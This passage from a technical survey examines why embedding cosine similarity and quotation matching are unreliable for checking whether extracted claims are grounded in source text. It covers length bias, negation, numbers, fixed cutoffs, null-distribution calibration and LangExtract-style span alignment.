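In these encoders, the token vectors of a text lie close together, so their mean represents them well. But a claim and its negation are much harder to tell apart than random Wikipedia texts. Closely packed vectors could also be a drawback for span similarity. If a program embeds a whole review in one run and all its tokens end up close together, every span has a similar mean, so similarity scores do little to distinguish the right span from the others.

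### The component that all tokens share

In the toy model, two texts with no words in common have a cosine of 0. With real embeddings, the cosine is higher because token vectors usually share a component, whatever the words are. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) reports that word vectors share a component up to half their average length.

Write each token's embedding as c + e, where c is the same for every token and e varies. Suppose that the e vectors average to zero, are unrelated to each other, and have a mean squared length of σ². Averaging T tokens leaves c unchanged, but the e vectors partly cancel out, and the squared length of their average is only about σ²/T. For two unrelated spans of T tokens, the dot product of the means is then about |c|², and the squared length of each mean is about |c|² + σ²/T. So

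cosine ≈ |c|² / (|c|² + σ²/T)

With |c|² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8, this gives unrelated spans a similarity of 0.20 at one token, 0.43 at three, 0.56 at five and 0.83 at 20. In this example, a score of 0.8 would be well above the level of unrelated text for a three-token opinion, but below it for a 20-token claim.

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived a more general formula for spans of different lengths and confirmed it on random vectors. They also used the language model Mistral-7B to embed English sentences and their translations. The ratio of the two token counts alone explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity for French and 33% for German.

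Length matters in ordinary prose too, though how much depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They then averaged the cosine over all pairs of comments:

| Model | 10 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, not trained for similarity | 0.904 | 0.968 |
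| BGE, trained for similarity | 0.452 | 0.612 |

A third model, mpnet, which was also trained for similarity, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length. A cosine of 0.6 would therefore be normal for two long comments in BGE but very high in mpnet.

However, the formula overstates the effect. Fitted to BGE's value at ten words, it predicts about 0.93 at 150 words, far above the measured 0.61. This is probably because the words in a comment are related. They share a topic, and their contextual vectors also reflect the same surrounding text. Averaging preserves this common part, as it does c, but the common part differs between comments and so keeps their means apart. It also makes mean embeddings useful for finding text on a given subject.

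*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares texts lengthened by repeating the same sentence with texts lengthened by joining different sentences. Joining random sentences brought the embeddings of different texts much closer together than repetition did, because repetition adds no new content for averaging to cancel out.

One remedy is to estimate c from a large collection of text and subtract it. *All-but-the-Top* describes a version that also removes a few dominant directions, and this version improved results by an average of 4% over 21 datasets. But subtraction doesn't reliably remove the effect of length. When Liu and Shu subtracted the mean from DeBERTa's embeddings, the average cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. They preferred to compare only texts of similar length.

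### Negation and changed quantities

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested how encoders handle negation, using sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether an encoder placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. Averaged over a range of encoders, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases when people had rated the partner as very dissimilar, and in 51.57% when they had rated it as roughly similar. The partner was usually closer only when it was a near-paraphrase, in 77.25% of cases.

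These encoders separate many paraphrases from negations, but they get nearly a quarter of the cases wrong even with very close paraphrases. For example, people rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as almost equivalent to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", but eight of nine encoders gave the negated sentence a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

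Models that match text with sound have a similar weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that in one of them, WAVE-7B, negating a sound in a description moved the embedding only 12% as far as replacing it with a different sound. The embeddings were also a much better guide to which sounds a description mentioned than to which of them it negated.

Embeddings capture numbers even less reliably. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the embedding of "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" should be closer to the question than that of "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". The correct answer was closer 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56% and the smaller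 ones 51%. The best single result was 74.2%, for one-place decimals below 1 such as 0.8, while average accuracy on four-digit integers was 50.0%.

This test is more demanding than a grounding check. The encoder has to rank 20 above 15, whereas a check on "lasted five hours" only requires it to distinguish five from nine. Changing a number usually lowers the cosine a little, but a harmless change of wording often lowers it more.

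### Could a better encoder solve the problem?

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that no encoder can separate all true paraphrases from sentences that differ only in roles, attachment or negation if each text gets a single vector and the decision depends only on cosine similarity. To be useful for search, an encoder must place a sentence close to the things it mentions and far from unrelated things. Under cosine similarity, the best position is roughly the normalised sum of the sentence's parts, which doesn't record their order or which adjective belongs to which noun. They conclude that any fixed cutoff will accept some reversals or reject some paraphrases.

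The theorem is informal and relies on earlier proofs about models that match images with text. It shows only that such pairs exist, not that they are common. The experiments are more informative about practical encoders. Ralev and colleagues trained four encoders on ordinary search data, with and without added pairs that had nearly the same words but different meanings. The added pairs lowered the similarity of negated sentences and of sentences with changed spatial relations, but the benefit was less clear for swapped roles. They also worsened search on new datasets, by 8 to 9% for three encoders and 40% for the fourth.

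Keeping the token vectors separate isn't enough to detect changes in meaning either. MaxSim matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other and averages the similarities. It gave nearly perfect scores to sentences with changed meanings, because every word still had a good match in the other text. A small network trained on the full grid of token similarities, including their positions, was much better at detecting the changes.

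### Separating wording from meaning

Most tests of negation make encoders look worse than they are. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words, so comparing ordinary reversals with ordinary restatements mixes a difference in meaning with a difference in wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated these differences while auditing software that compares a cosine with a fixed cutoff to remove duplicate documents, grade answers, or check that a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning.

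Frias measured wording by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of distinct tokens that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original sentence, and full restatements about 0.06. Frias then built a set of pairs in which meaning and overlap varied independently. Here is an invented example for the sentence "The speakers are loud enough for a party":

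| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | The speakers are plenty loud for a party | Thirty guests were talking and we still heard every song |
| **Opposite meaning** | The speakers are hardly loud enough for a party | Once people started chatting, the music vanished |

Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, deciding whether two hypotheses are the same and deciding whether a rewritten text still respects a constraint. Each task had ten original sentences with four variants each, which makes 80 pairs in all. Running every configuration on both tasks gave 18 combinations.

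The naive comparison uses only two of the four cells: reversals in similar words and faithful restatements in different words. Its AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations and never above 0.040. An AUROC of zero means every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement. The toy model predicts this, because it gives a high score to a one-word edit and 0 to a paraphrase in new words.

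When Frias compared only pairs with similar overlap, the same configurations had AUROCs from 0.440 to 0.815. The most important comparison for a grounding check is between full reversals and paraphrases, which both had an overlap of about 0.72. The two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 on it. The same embeddings separated similar from different wording almost perfectly, at 0.975 to 1.000.

These results show that some encoders carry a usable signal for negation, contrary to the common belief that embeddings can't represent it. Wording has a much larger effect on the cosine, though, and hides that signal in a test that doesn't control for word overlap. Frias was also misled by this, and for a time treated it as a main finding that reversals move an embedding less than restatements do, which held in 180 of 180 comparisons. With overlap held constant, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36.

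Two other results support this. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that, in text encoders trained alongside images, adding "not" shifts the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. Without retraining the encoders, Cao improved how well they handle negation by giving more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations, whereas plain cosine weights all dimensions equally.

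### Fixed cutoffs and failed repairs

A fixed cutoff loses much of the signal because the best cutoff depends on how much wording the two texts share. In Frias's data, the best cutoffs for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.26. Frias tried five cutoffs, from 0.30 to 0.95, used in existing software or recommended by vendors. With these cutoffs, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700 across all configurations and tasks, with a median of 0.525, barely better than guessing.

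One of the audited checks, already in production use, was meant to flag a rewritten instruction as having drifted from the original if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites with changed meanings, and it flagged none of them because the lowest cosine was 0.832. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness gave a cosine of 0.9608.

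The check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it simply approved everything. The cutoff was clearly too low, but raising it wouldn't have helped much, since even a cutoff tuned on the test data gave a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58. Negation wasn't the worst problem. This table gives the AUROC for each kind of change on the two sets of rewrites:

| Change | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
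| weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Frias then tested three repairs. The first replaced the encoder with mxbai, one of the two strongest, which scored 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second, no better than guessing. The second combined the cosine with the Jaccard overlap to allow for shared wording. Frias had predicted that this would work, but it scored 0.750 on the first set and only 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. The faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so a correction that suited one set didn't suit the other. The third repair, an entailment model, had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second.

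With ten pairs per cell, many individual estimates could be due to chance. One annotator supplied the labels, and a language model generated the texts, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions. The second set also came from a model in a separate session, not an independent person. The broad pattern fits the other measurements, but the exact figures could change a lot with more data.

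Frias also tested encoders on whole texts, not means over spans, so the figures don't transfer directly to SemSim or a similar score. Many extracted claims copy the source exactly or nearly so, so fewer faithful claims will look like distant paraphrases than with rewritten instructions. The difficult cases are near copies, such as "lasted about nine hours" and "lasted only five hours" for a review that says "lasted nine hours". A span score for these depends on whether the encoder can separate harmless edits from harmful ones at the same overlap. In Frias's tests, some encoders could do this, but the one in production could not.

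## How do span length, the maximum and the cutoff change the score?

A span similarity score depends on both the encoder and the rule for choosing which spans to compare with the claim. The program keeps only the best match, and someone has to decide how low its score can be before the claim counts as ungrounded.

### A fixed length tolerance

Nie and Sun used a tolerance of two tokens for every opinion, which is large relative to a short claim and very small relative to a long one. In the toy model, where the vectors of different words are at right angles, a claim with L different words and a span with n different words have a cosine of k/√(Ln) if they share k words. The last column of this table gives the cosine when a span contains the whole claim and two other words.

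| Claim length | Allowed spans | Longest span relative to claim | Cosine with two extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 1 to 4 tokens | 200% | 0.71 |
| 8 tokens | 6 to 10 tokens | 125% | 0.89 |
| 20 tokens | 18 to 22 tokens | 110% | 0.95 |

A two-token claim can match a single word, so "bright screen" would score 0.71 against any review that contains the word "screen", whatever the reviewer thought of it. For a 20-token claim, the length limits are tight enough that if the reviewer took 25 words to say the same thing, no candidate span covers the whole passage. A tolerance of a quarter of the claim's length would allow a span that covers it, but wider spans help less than one might expect.

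The score can fail to separate true claims from false ones when a claim condenses a long sentence. Suppose a reviewer wrote "The battery, which I charged overnight before our hike, lasted nine hours", and the model extracted "battery lasted nine hours". The span from "battery" to "hours" has 11 words, but the longest allowed span has six. The best candidate is "lasted nine hours", with an illustrative cosine of 0.87. That span doesn't mention the battery, so the false claim "speakers lasted nine hours" also gets 0.87. A larger tolerance would change neither score, because the seven words between "battery" and "lasted" dilute the average, leaving the 11-word span with a cosine of only 0.60 with the true claim.

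Claims also get longer when the extractor replaces pronouns with names. For example, it might turn the source sentence "It lasted nine hours on the first day" into the claim "Corvo X2 battery lasted nine hours" (a product name invented for this example). The claim is correct and more useful than "lasted nine hours", but its toy score is 0.61, while the false claim "lasted five hours" scores 0.67 against the same sentence. Real tokenizers probably make this worse because they tend to split unusual names into several tokens, each of which lowers the average. One remedy is to score the claim before the model adds the name, and to check the name separately.

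Evidence can also lie in two distant places. A review might open with the nine hours and end with "By March it only managed four". The claim "battery life dropped from nine hours to four" needs both sentences, but the program keeps only the best match. With static embeddings, deleting the sentence that matched less well wouldn't change the score, although the review would no longer support the claim. Splitting the claim into two facts and scoring each one would catch this. Splitting works less well when the claim is mainly about how the two facts are related, for example that the new battery lasts longer than the old one.

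A short window can cut off a negation. For the claim "speakers loud", the reviewer wrote "I would not call the speakers loud". With Δ = 2, the longest candidate has four tokens, such as "call the speakers loud", but the shortest span that includes both "not" and "loud" has five. The verbatim rule gives this claim a score of 1, but even without that rule, the program would never compare the claim with a span that includes both words.

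Widening the window by raising Δ to 3 doesn't change the score. "Not call the speakers loud" becomes a candidate, but the program still picks "speakers loud", whose static vectors match the claim exactly. Because the score is a maximum, it depends only on the best-matching span, which here leaves out the "not". Contextual embeddings might help a little, because the vector for "loud" would partly reflect the negation before it.

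### Why longer sources score higher

Adding a candidate never lowers a maximum. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (Edy, Conti and Macé, 2026) examines how this affects search engines that match texts token by token with MaxSim. In a *causal* encoder, a token's vector depends only on the text before it. Appending text to a passage therefore adds new vectors without changing the old ones, so the passage's score cannot fall.

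Edy and colleagues tested for length bias on 649 queries and 56,718 passages. A causal model with one vector per token wrongly returned passages that were much longer than the relevant ones, while a causal model with one vector per passage returned passages much closer to the relevant length. Because these are two different models, the difference may not come entirely from the number of vectors. In *bidirectional* encoders, where each vector depends on the text on both sides, adding text changes the existing vectors and can lower the score. The researchers found a weaker bias in these encoders, mainly for unusually short or long passages.

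Span similarity should behave in the same way, and we can estimate by how much. With Δ = 2, a five-token claim has 155 candidate spans in a 35-token source and 430 in a 90-token one. These are roughly the average lengths of Nie and Sun's industrial and Yelp reviews. Suppose the claim is invented, and its similarities to the spans are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected maximum of n draws is then roughly

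μ + σ√(2 ln n)

The square root is 3.18 for 155 spans and 3.48 for 430, so the longer review adds about 0.3σ, or 0.03 if σ is 0.1.

The formula is only approximate. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper in probability theory, gives a correction that lowers the two values to about 2.7 and 3.0 but hardly changes the gap. The spans also aren't independent, because neighbouring ones share most of their tokens. According to the same paper, σ√(2 ln n) is still an upper limit on how far each expected maximum lies above the mean, whatever the dependence, but this doesn't limit the gap between the two maxima. Counting only five-token spans that don't overlap leaves 7 in the shorter review and 18 in the longer one, and the formula's gap grows to 0.43σ.

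Even that is far too small to explain the higher Yelp scores in HADSF, where Llama 3B scored 0.22 more on Yelp than on industrial products. For the number of spans alone to account for this difference, σ would have to be at least 0.5, which is implausible for cosines that can't exceed 1. Also, an opinion copied word for word scores 1 in a review of any length, so chance can't raise its score.

Longer reviews also tend to cover more subjects, which the formula ignores. Seven sentences about a dinner are more likely than three sentences about a drill bit to contain something close to an invented opinion. This effect could well be larger than the statistical one. It can't be calculated from the span counts, and measuring it requires scoring claims against sources they didn't come from.

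### Sentences and larger windows

A simple alternative is to compare the claim with whole sentences. In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose this for chatbots in banks, where regulators expect checks that people can explain. Their method scores each sentence of an answer by its cosine similarity to the closest source sentence, then averages the scores. It also flags the lowest-scoring sentence as a possible hallucination.

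With this unit, the program always compares "speakers loud" with text that includes the "not", though the word may barely affect the encoder's output. The sentence also contains the sister's opinion, which makes the match less exact. Evidence split between two distant sentences is as much of a problem as before.

The number of candidates still matters when the candidates are sentences. Nie and Sun's industrial reviews average about three sentences and their Yelp reviews about seven. The expected maximum of three independent normal draws is 0.85σ above the mean, and that of seven is 1.35σ above it. This gap of 0.5σ is slightly larger than the one for spans, because adding candidates raises the expected maximum most when there are few of them.

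Larger windows keep more context together. In *EvidenT*, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) evaluated a question-answering assistant at Bloomberg on about 500 real employee queries. They cut answers and documents into windows of 256 tokens, each starting 50 tokens after the previous one, so any passage of up to about 200 tokens falls entirely inside some window. A *cross-encoder*, a model that reads two texts together instead of embedding each separately, then scored every pair of windows for relevance.

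They summarised these scores in two ways. SemMax is the single highest score for any pair. SemRecall takes the best match for each window of the answer and averages them. The scores have no fixed scale, but the differences between the two are telling:

| Model and method | SemMax | SemRecall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, plain prompt | 3.28 | −0.39 |
| Llama 8B, EvidenT | 5.36 | 4.39 |
| Llama 70B, plain prompt | 4.10 | 1.93 |
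| Llama 70B, EvidenT | 5.99 | 5.45 |

With a plain prompt, the smaller model's answers usually had some part that matched the document well, while much of the rest matched poorly. SemMax alone would not have shown this. A short extracted claim fits in one window, so the distinction between its best-matching part and the rest disappears. A 90-token review also fits in one window, so there is only one candidate and taking the maximum can't inflate the score. But the cross-encoder scores relevance, and a review can be highly relevant to a claim it contradicts.

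### Similarity as a way to find evidence

Another approach uses similarity only to find the evidence, then scores the claim against it with a different measure. An early example is *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023), a method for checking summaries of scientific papers. For each summary sentence, it finds the three most similar source sentences and joins each to its neighbours on either side. It then scores the summary sentence against each of these three snippets using BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the sentence given the snippet, and keeps the highest score.

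On their own collection of summaries, the result had a Kendall's tau of 0.61 with human judgements. (Kendall's tau is a rank correlation, like Spearman's.) BARTScore on its own, which had to cut off the end of long papers, reached 0.39 on medical papers and 0.49 on physics and other sciences. Retrieving more sentences didn't help:

| Source sentences retrieved | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.605 |
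| 3 | 0.610 |
| 11 | 0.590 |
| all | 0.575 |

We would expect this slight decline if extra candidates mostly gave unsupported sentences more chances to match by accident, but with 90 summaries the differences could easily be noise. Scoring three snippets instead of every sentence mainly saved time, taking 8 seconds rather than 134 for 15 summaries.

The figure of 0.61 probably overstates how well the score agrees with human judgement. The annotators didn't read the papers, but judged each summary sentence against two snippets that the researchers had chosen by embedding similarity. The human labels and the automatic score therefore both depend on the assumption that the evidence is in the most similar passages. On another collection, whose annotators considered the whole article, Bishop and colleagues got a tau of only 0.29, though this was still higher than for any other metric they tried.

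Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used the same retrieval method with six newer or better-known metrics. The sources were science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. They widened the context from the retrieved sentence alone to one and then two neighbours on each side. The average scores on the court judgments were:

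| Metric | Sentence alone | One neighbour | Two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| UniEval | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| BARTScore | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Wider context raised scores most for AlignScore and MiniCheck, two models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. Scores hardly changed for the two SummaC metrics, which apply an NLI model to pairs of sentences. But on the computer science papers, MiniCheck's score fell from 0.17 to 0.15 with wider context.

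Mujahid and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that most metrics use the extra context. This is plausible for legal arguments, which often run over several sentences. But they had no human labels and scored only the original summaries. A metric that gives higher scores to longer passages regardless of content would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, they would have to show that unsupported claims gain less.

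To study scattered evidence, they also computed each summary sentence's average cosine similarity with all the sentences of the source, which is high for broad statements that touch on many parts of it. These broad sentences generally got lower scores on the judgments and the stories, but the trend was often reversed on the computer science papers, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point. Without labels, we can't tell whether the broad sentences were harder to check or more often wrong.

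In the third part of the test, GPT-4o rewrote the summaries in seven ways meant to keep them faithful, such as paraphrasing, shortening, or replacing a statement with an equivalent negation. Every metric's scores changed to some degree. AlignScore dropped sharply on paraphrased, shortened and negated summaries of court judgments, and UniEval handled equivalent negations badly on all three datasets. So applying a better check to the retrieved passage doesn't remove the problem with condensed claims, at least for these metrics.

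### Choosing a cutoff

A cutoff that works for one encoder may be useless for another. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A cutoff of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another, even though all six ranked the pairs about equally well. Tacheny then fitted a rising curve for each encoder to convert its cosines to the human rating scale. Before the conversion, 29% to 73% of the pairs scoring above 0.8 also had human ratings of at least 0.8. After it, 79% to 86% did.

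This calibration makes encoders comparable, but a rising curve never changes the order of two scores, so it can't make a check better at separating supported from unsupported claims. The human ratings also measured similarity, so even a perfectly calibrated 0.9 for "lasted five hours" would only mean that people find the two phrases very similar.

For a grounding check, a more useful reference point is how high a claim scores against a source that has nothing to do with it. The scores of many such mismatched pairs form a *null distribution*, and it takes no human labels to get one:

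1. Pair each claim with a source chosen at random from the other sources, of about the same length as its own.
2. Score these pairs with exactly the same program, including the length tolerance and the maximum.
3. Group the scores by claim length, for example 1 to 3 tokens, 4 to 8, and 9 or more.
4. In each group, set the cutoff at a high percentile, such as the 95th.

About 5% of mismatched claims would then pass. The program searches the wrong source the same way it searches the right one, so the null distribution includes the inflation from taking the maximum, as well as the effects of overlapping spans and of the component that all embeddings share.

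In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on 11,528 questions from Reddit. They compared answers from five language models with people's replies to the same question, and then with replies to a different question. BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by similarity, gave the real pairs 85% to 87%, only one to three points more than the mismatched pairs. For word overlap, they kept the best match among all the replies to a question, 56 on average, and they note that taking this maximum raised the scores of mismatched answers too.

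*BERTScore* (2019) describes an older correction of this kind. It scores a million random sentence pairs, takes their average b, and rescales each score x to (x − b)/(1 − b), so that unrelated text gets about 0 and a perfect match gets 1. This makes scores easier to read, but b is a single number for each model and language, so it doesn't adjust for length.

Each length group needs its own cutoff because, in some encoders, unrelated texts get higher cosines as they get longer. With DeBERTa, a single cutoff of 0.95 would reject the typical unrelated pair of short Reddit comments but accept the typical unrelated pair of long ones. Liu and Shu tested how much this matters by replacing every comment in their data with a random one of similar length. The replacements reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal forums, so length could account for most of what looked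 like a difference in meaning. If source lengths vary a lot, grouping by them is worthwhile too.

The generic claim "works great" appears word for word in thousands of reviews, so many of its mismatched sources do support it. For two-token claims the 95th percentile could even be 1, and then only exact copies would reach the cutoff. A high score for such a claim is almost no evidence that the model read the right review.

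The more serious limit of a null distribution is that it is built from mismatched claims, which are easy to detect. It gives a reasonable cutoff for catching "bright screen" in a review that never mentions a screen. But an unsupported claim such as "lasted five hours" will easily clear the same cutoff, because the review discusses how long the battery lasted. The null distribution also doesn't give the false positive rate, which depends on how low supported claims can score. Solving both problems requires claims that people have labelled. Sudjianto and colleagues suggest using one labelled sample to turn scores into probabilities of human agreement, and a second to find which scores are too uncertain for an automatic verdict, so that a person can check those claims.

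Whatever the cutoff, a set of close paraphrases can have the same mean score as a mix of exact copies and inventions. A useful report would also give the share of exact copies, the share of claims below the cutoff in each length group, and a histogram of the remaining scores next to the null distribution. If the two distributions largely overlap, the score can't be used to separate those claims from claims about a different source.

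## When is matching the words themselves enough?

Another way to check a claim is to make the model quote its evidence and then search the source for the quotation. The search takes milliseconds and needs no embeddings, and it shows a reader which words the claim is based on. The quotation doesn't have to resemble the claim. For the claim "runs for a full working day", a model could quote "The battery lasted nine hours on the first day". Some extractors instead require the extracted text itself to be copied from the source.

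A strict search fails on trivial differences, such as a curly quotation mark or a double space, so programs usually standardise both texts first. Of the quotations that Claude Haiku 4.5 attached to its clinical answers, Zhang and colleagues found 44.8% in the guidelines character for character, and another 23.9% once they ignored differences in formatting. They also accepted some quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, which is riskier because the missing text can change the meaning, even when it is only one word, as in "I would … call the speakers loud" from the battery review.

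Very short quotations can match by accident. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system that accepts a quotation only if it is one unbroken stretch of the source with at least two words and eight characters. This rule rejects "fun" matched inside "refund", but it can still accept a two-word fragment such as "speakers loud".

### Exact, partial and fuzzy matches

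*Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) describes Google's open-source extraction library and gives an example prompt that tells the model to use exact text and not to paraphrase. The library then maps each extraction to its position in the source. LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans* explains this mapping in a guide to a version written in the programming language Elixir, which follows Google's version 1.6.0.

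The program first looks for exact copies of all the extractions together, in order, so if the model extracts the same name twice, the second extraction maps to the second mention. Each extraction that is left over then goes through these steps until one succeeds:

1. Find all its words side by side in the source, ignoring capital letters. The status is *exact*.
2. Find the longest run of its words that begins with its first word. The status is *lesser*.
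3. Find its words in the right order, but allow gaps and treat forms such as "speaker" and "speakers" as the same word. *Coverage* is the share of the extraction's words that match. *Density* is the number of matching words divided by the length of the source stretch that contains them. If coverage is at least 0.75 and density at least 1/3, the status is *fuzzy*.
4. Otherwise the status is *not found*, and the extraction gets no position.

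An exact status means the reviewer doesn't need to check the copying. A lesser status means the extraction contains more than the matching source text, typically because the model joined two separate passages or added words. A fuzzy status means the source contains roughly these words, so the reviewer should compare the extraction with the source. If the program can't find an extraction in the source, the model usually paraphrased or invented it, but sometimes copied it from the examples in the prompt.

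The battery review shows that an inexact status can cover both a harmless variation and a reversal of meaning. "It lasted nine hours" is harmless. Every word except "It" occurs in the review, so coverage is 3/4, density is 1 and the status is fuzzy. "She would call the speakers loud" is also fuzzy, with coverage and density both 5/6, although it omits the review's "not".

"Lasted five hours" gets the status lesser because the program matches only its first word, "lasted". A reviewer can see that the match stops just before the wrong number. But the LangExtract instructions suggest keeping every extraction that has a position, which would include this one. Switching off partial matches excludes it, because its coverage is only 2/3, but "battery lasted five hours" reaches 3/4 and still gets the status fuzzy. A program that needs faithful copies should accept only exact matches.

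LangExtract also lets the model attach attributes to an extraction, such as an emotion or a dosage. The program doesn't look for these in the source, and the guide calls them untrusted. An exact status therefore shows that the extracted phrase appears in the source, but not that the source supports an emotion attached to it.

### How often the quotation is missing

Published match rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) asked 14 open models to copy out the phrases that express emotion in transcripts of real speech. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts about climate models, and the paragraphs that support them, from 2,000 papers. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*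 (Wang, 2026) searched for 5.4 million short quotations in descriptions of plants and animals.

| Study | What counts as a match | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Sampath and colleagues, three small models | identical, ignoring punctuation and capitals | 12.3% to 16.3% |
| Acharya and colleagues, all evidence | string similarity of at least 80% | 7.74% |
| | at least 75% | 6.79% |
| | at least 70% | 6.14% |
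| Acharya and colleagues, without tables and figures | at least 80% | 1.44% |
| | at least 75% | 1.04% |
| | at least 70% | 0.63% |
| Wang | identical | 9.88% |
| Zhang and colleagues, fourteen models | identical, reformatted or with an ellipsis | 0% to 33.8% |

Sampath and colleagues count every phrase missing from the source as a hallucination, even if the model only corrected the speaker's grammar. The three models were Phi-4 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.1 8B copied simple passages perfectly in a preliminary test but altered or invented 15.2% of its phrases in the real task, so an inability to copy can't be the whole explanation. When the models had to repeat the whole text and mark the phrases in it, the rate was 5% or lower, but only larger models took that version of the test.

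In the climate study, lowering the threshold made much less difference than leaving out tables and figures. Gemini read the original PDFs, but the search ran on text extracted by another program, and the two often rendered the same table differently. Gemini also had instructions to replace references such as "this model" with full names, so when it followed them, its evidence wouldn't quite match the extracted text.

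Fuzzy character matching can score a wrong claim higher than a faithful one. A common score is twice the number of characters that two strings share in order, divided by their total length. "Lasted five hours" and "lasted nine hours" share 15 characters out of a total of 34, so they score 88%. "The battery lasted nine hours" faithfully fills in the pronoun in "It lasted nine hours" but scores only 78%. An 80% threshold would therefore accept the wrong number and reject the faithful version. In paragraph-length evidence, neither change would affect the score much.

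A second search failed to find almost a tenth of Wang's quotations, although all of them had supposedly passed an exact search before the program stored them. Some came from a separate database field that the second search didn't cover, which explains at most 46% of the misses. Another reason Wang gives is that the database stored quotation marks with an extra backslash. Failures like these are better evidence of how a program stores text than of invention by the model.

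An exact search for a model's quotations works best on the same text that the model read. In *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, Qiao and Dick (2026) tested whether a model could extract all of a datasheet's specifications in one go. They gave it a plain-text version instead of the PDF, partly so that an exact search of that text for the model's quotations would be fair.

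Many recent models quote almost perfectly when they are given the text. In the clinical study, at least 97% of the quotations from each of ten of the fourteen models were genuine, as were all the quotations from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For such models, searching the source for the quotation will rarely catch an error, and most of the remaining errors are genuine quotations that don't support the claim.

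### From a located quotation to a supported claim

Finding a quotation in the source proves that the words are there, but not that they support the claim. Among claims with a genuine quotation, Zhang and colleagues found that the quotation fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0%, depending on the model. For example, GLM-5.2 generated a claim that two statins, at specified doses, can lower LDL cholesterol by at least half. The accompanying quotation recommended both drugs by name for high-risk patients, but included neither the doses nor the size of the reduction.

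In Wang's sample of 100 facts, by contrast, the quotation supported the fact every time, which puts the true rate above about 96% for the kinds of facts sampled. Wang was the only rater, and the task was also much easier than for the clinical claims. Each fact was a single value, such as a minimum temperature, and most quotations were short phrases that would state it directly. The clinical claims were full sentences that often made several points, and support was lower for longer ones. Most models also did better when Zhang and colleagues prompted them to quote support for every point.

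Qiao and Dick used a two-step check for the specifications that GPT-5.4 extracted in one go from 20 hardware datasheets. The model had to quote the exact supporting text for each specification. A program first searched the datasheet for the quotation and counted the specification as unfaithful if the quotation was missing. Otherwise, a language model judged whether the quotation supported the specification, including its value and operating conditions. A specification failed if its own quotation didn't support it, even if another page did. In total, 76.1% of the specifications counted as faithful.

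The paper's own method, which extracts specifications from one section at a time, scored 98.8%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The judge for this method read the specification's whole source section, so there was no quotation to miscopy and more text in which to find support. The paper also doesn't report how many of the one-go method's failures came from each step. These are worth counting separately because a missing quotation and an irrelevant one need different fixes.

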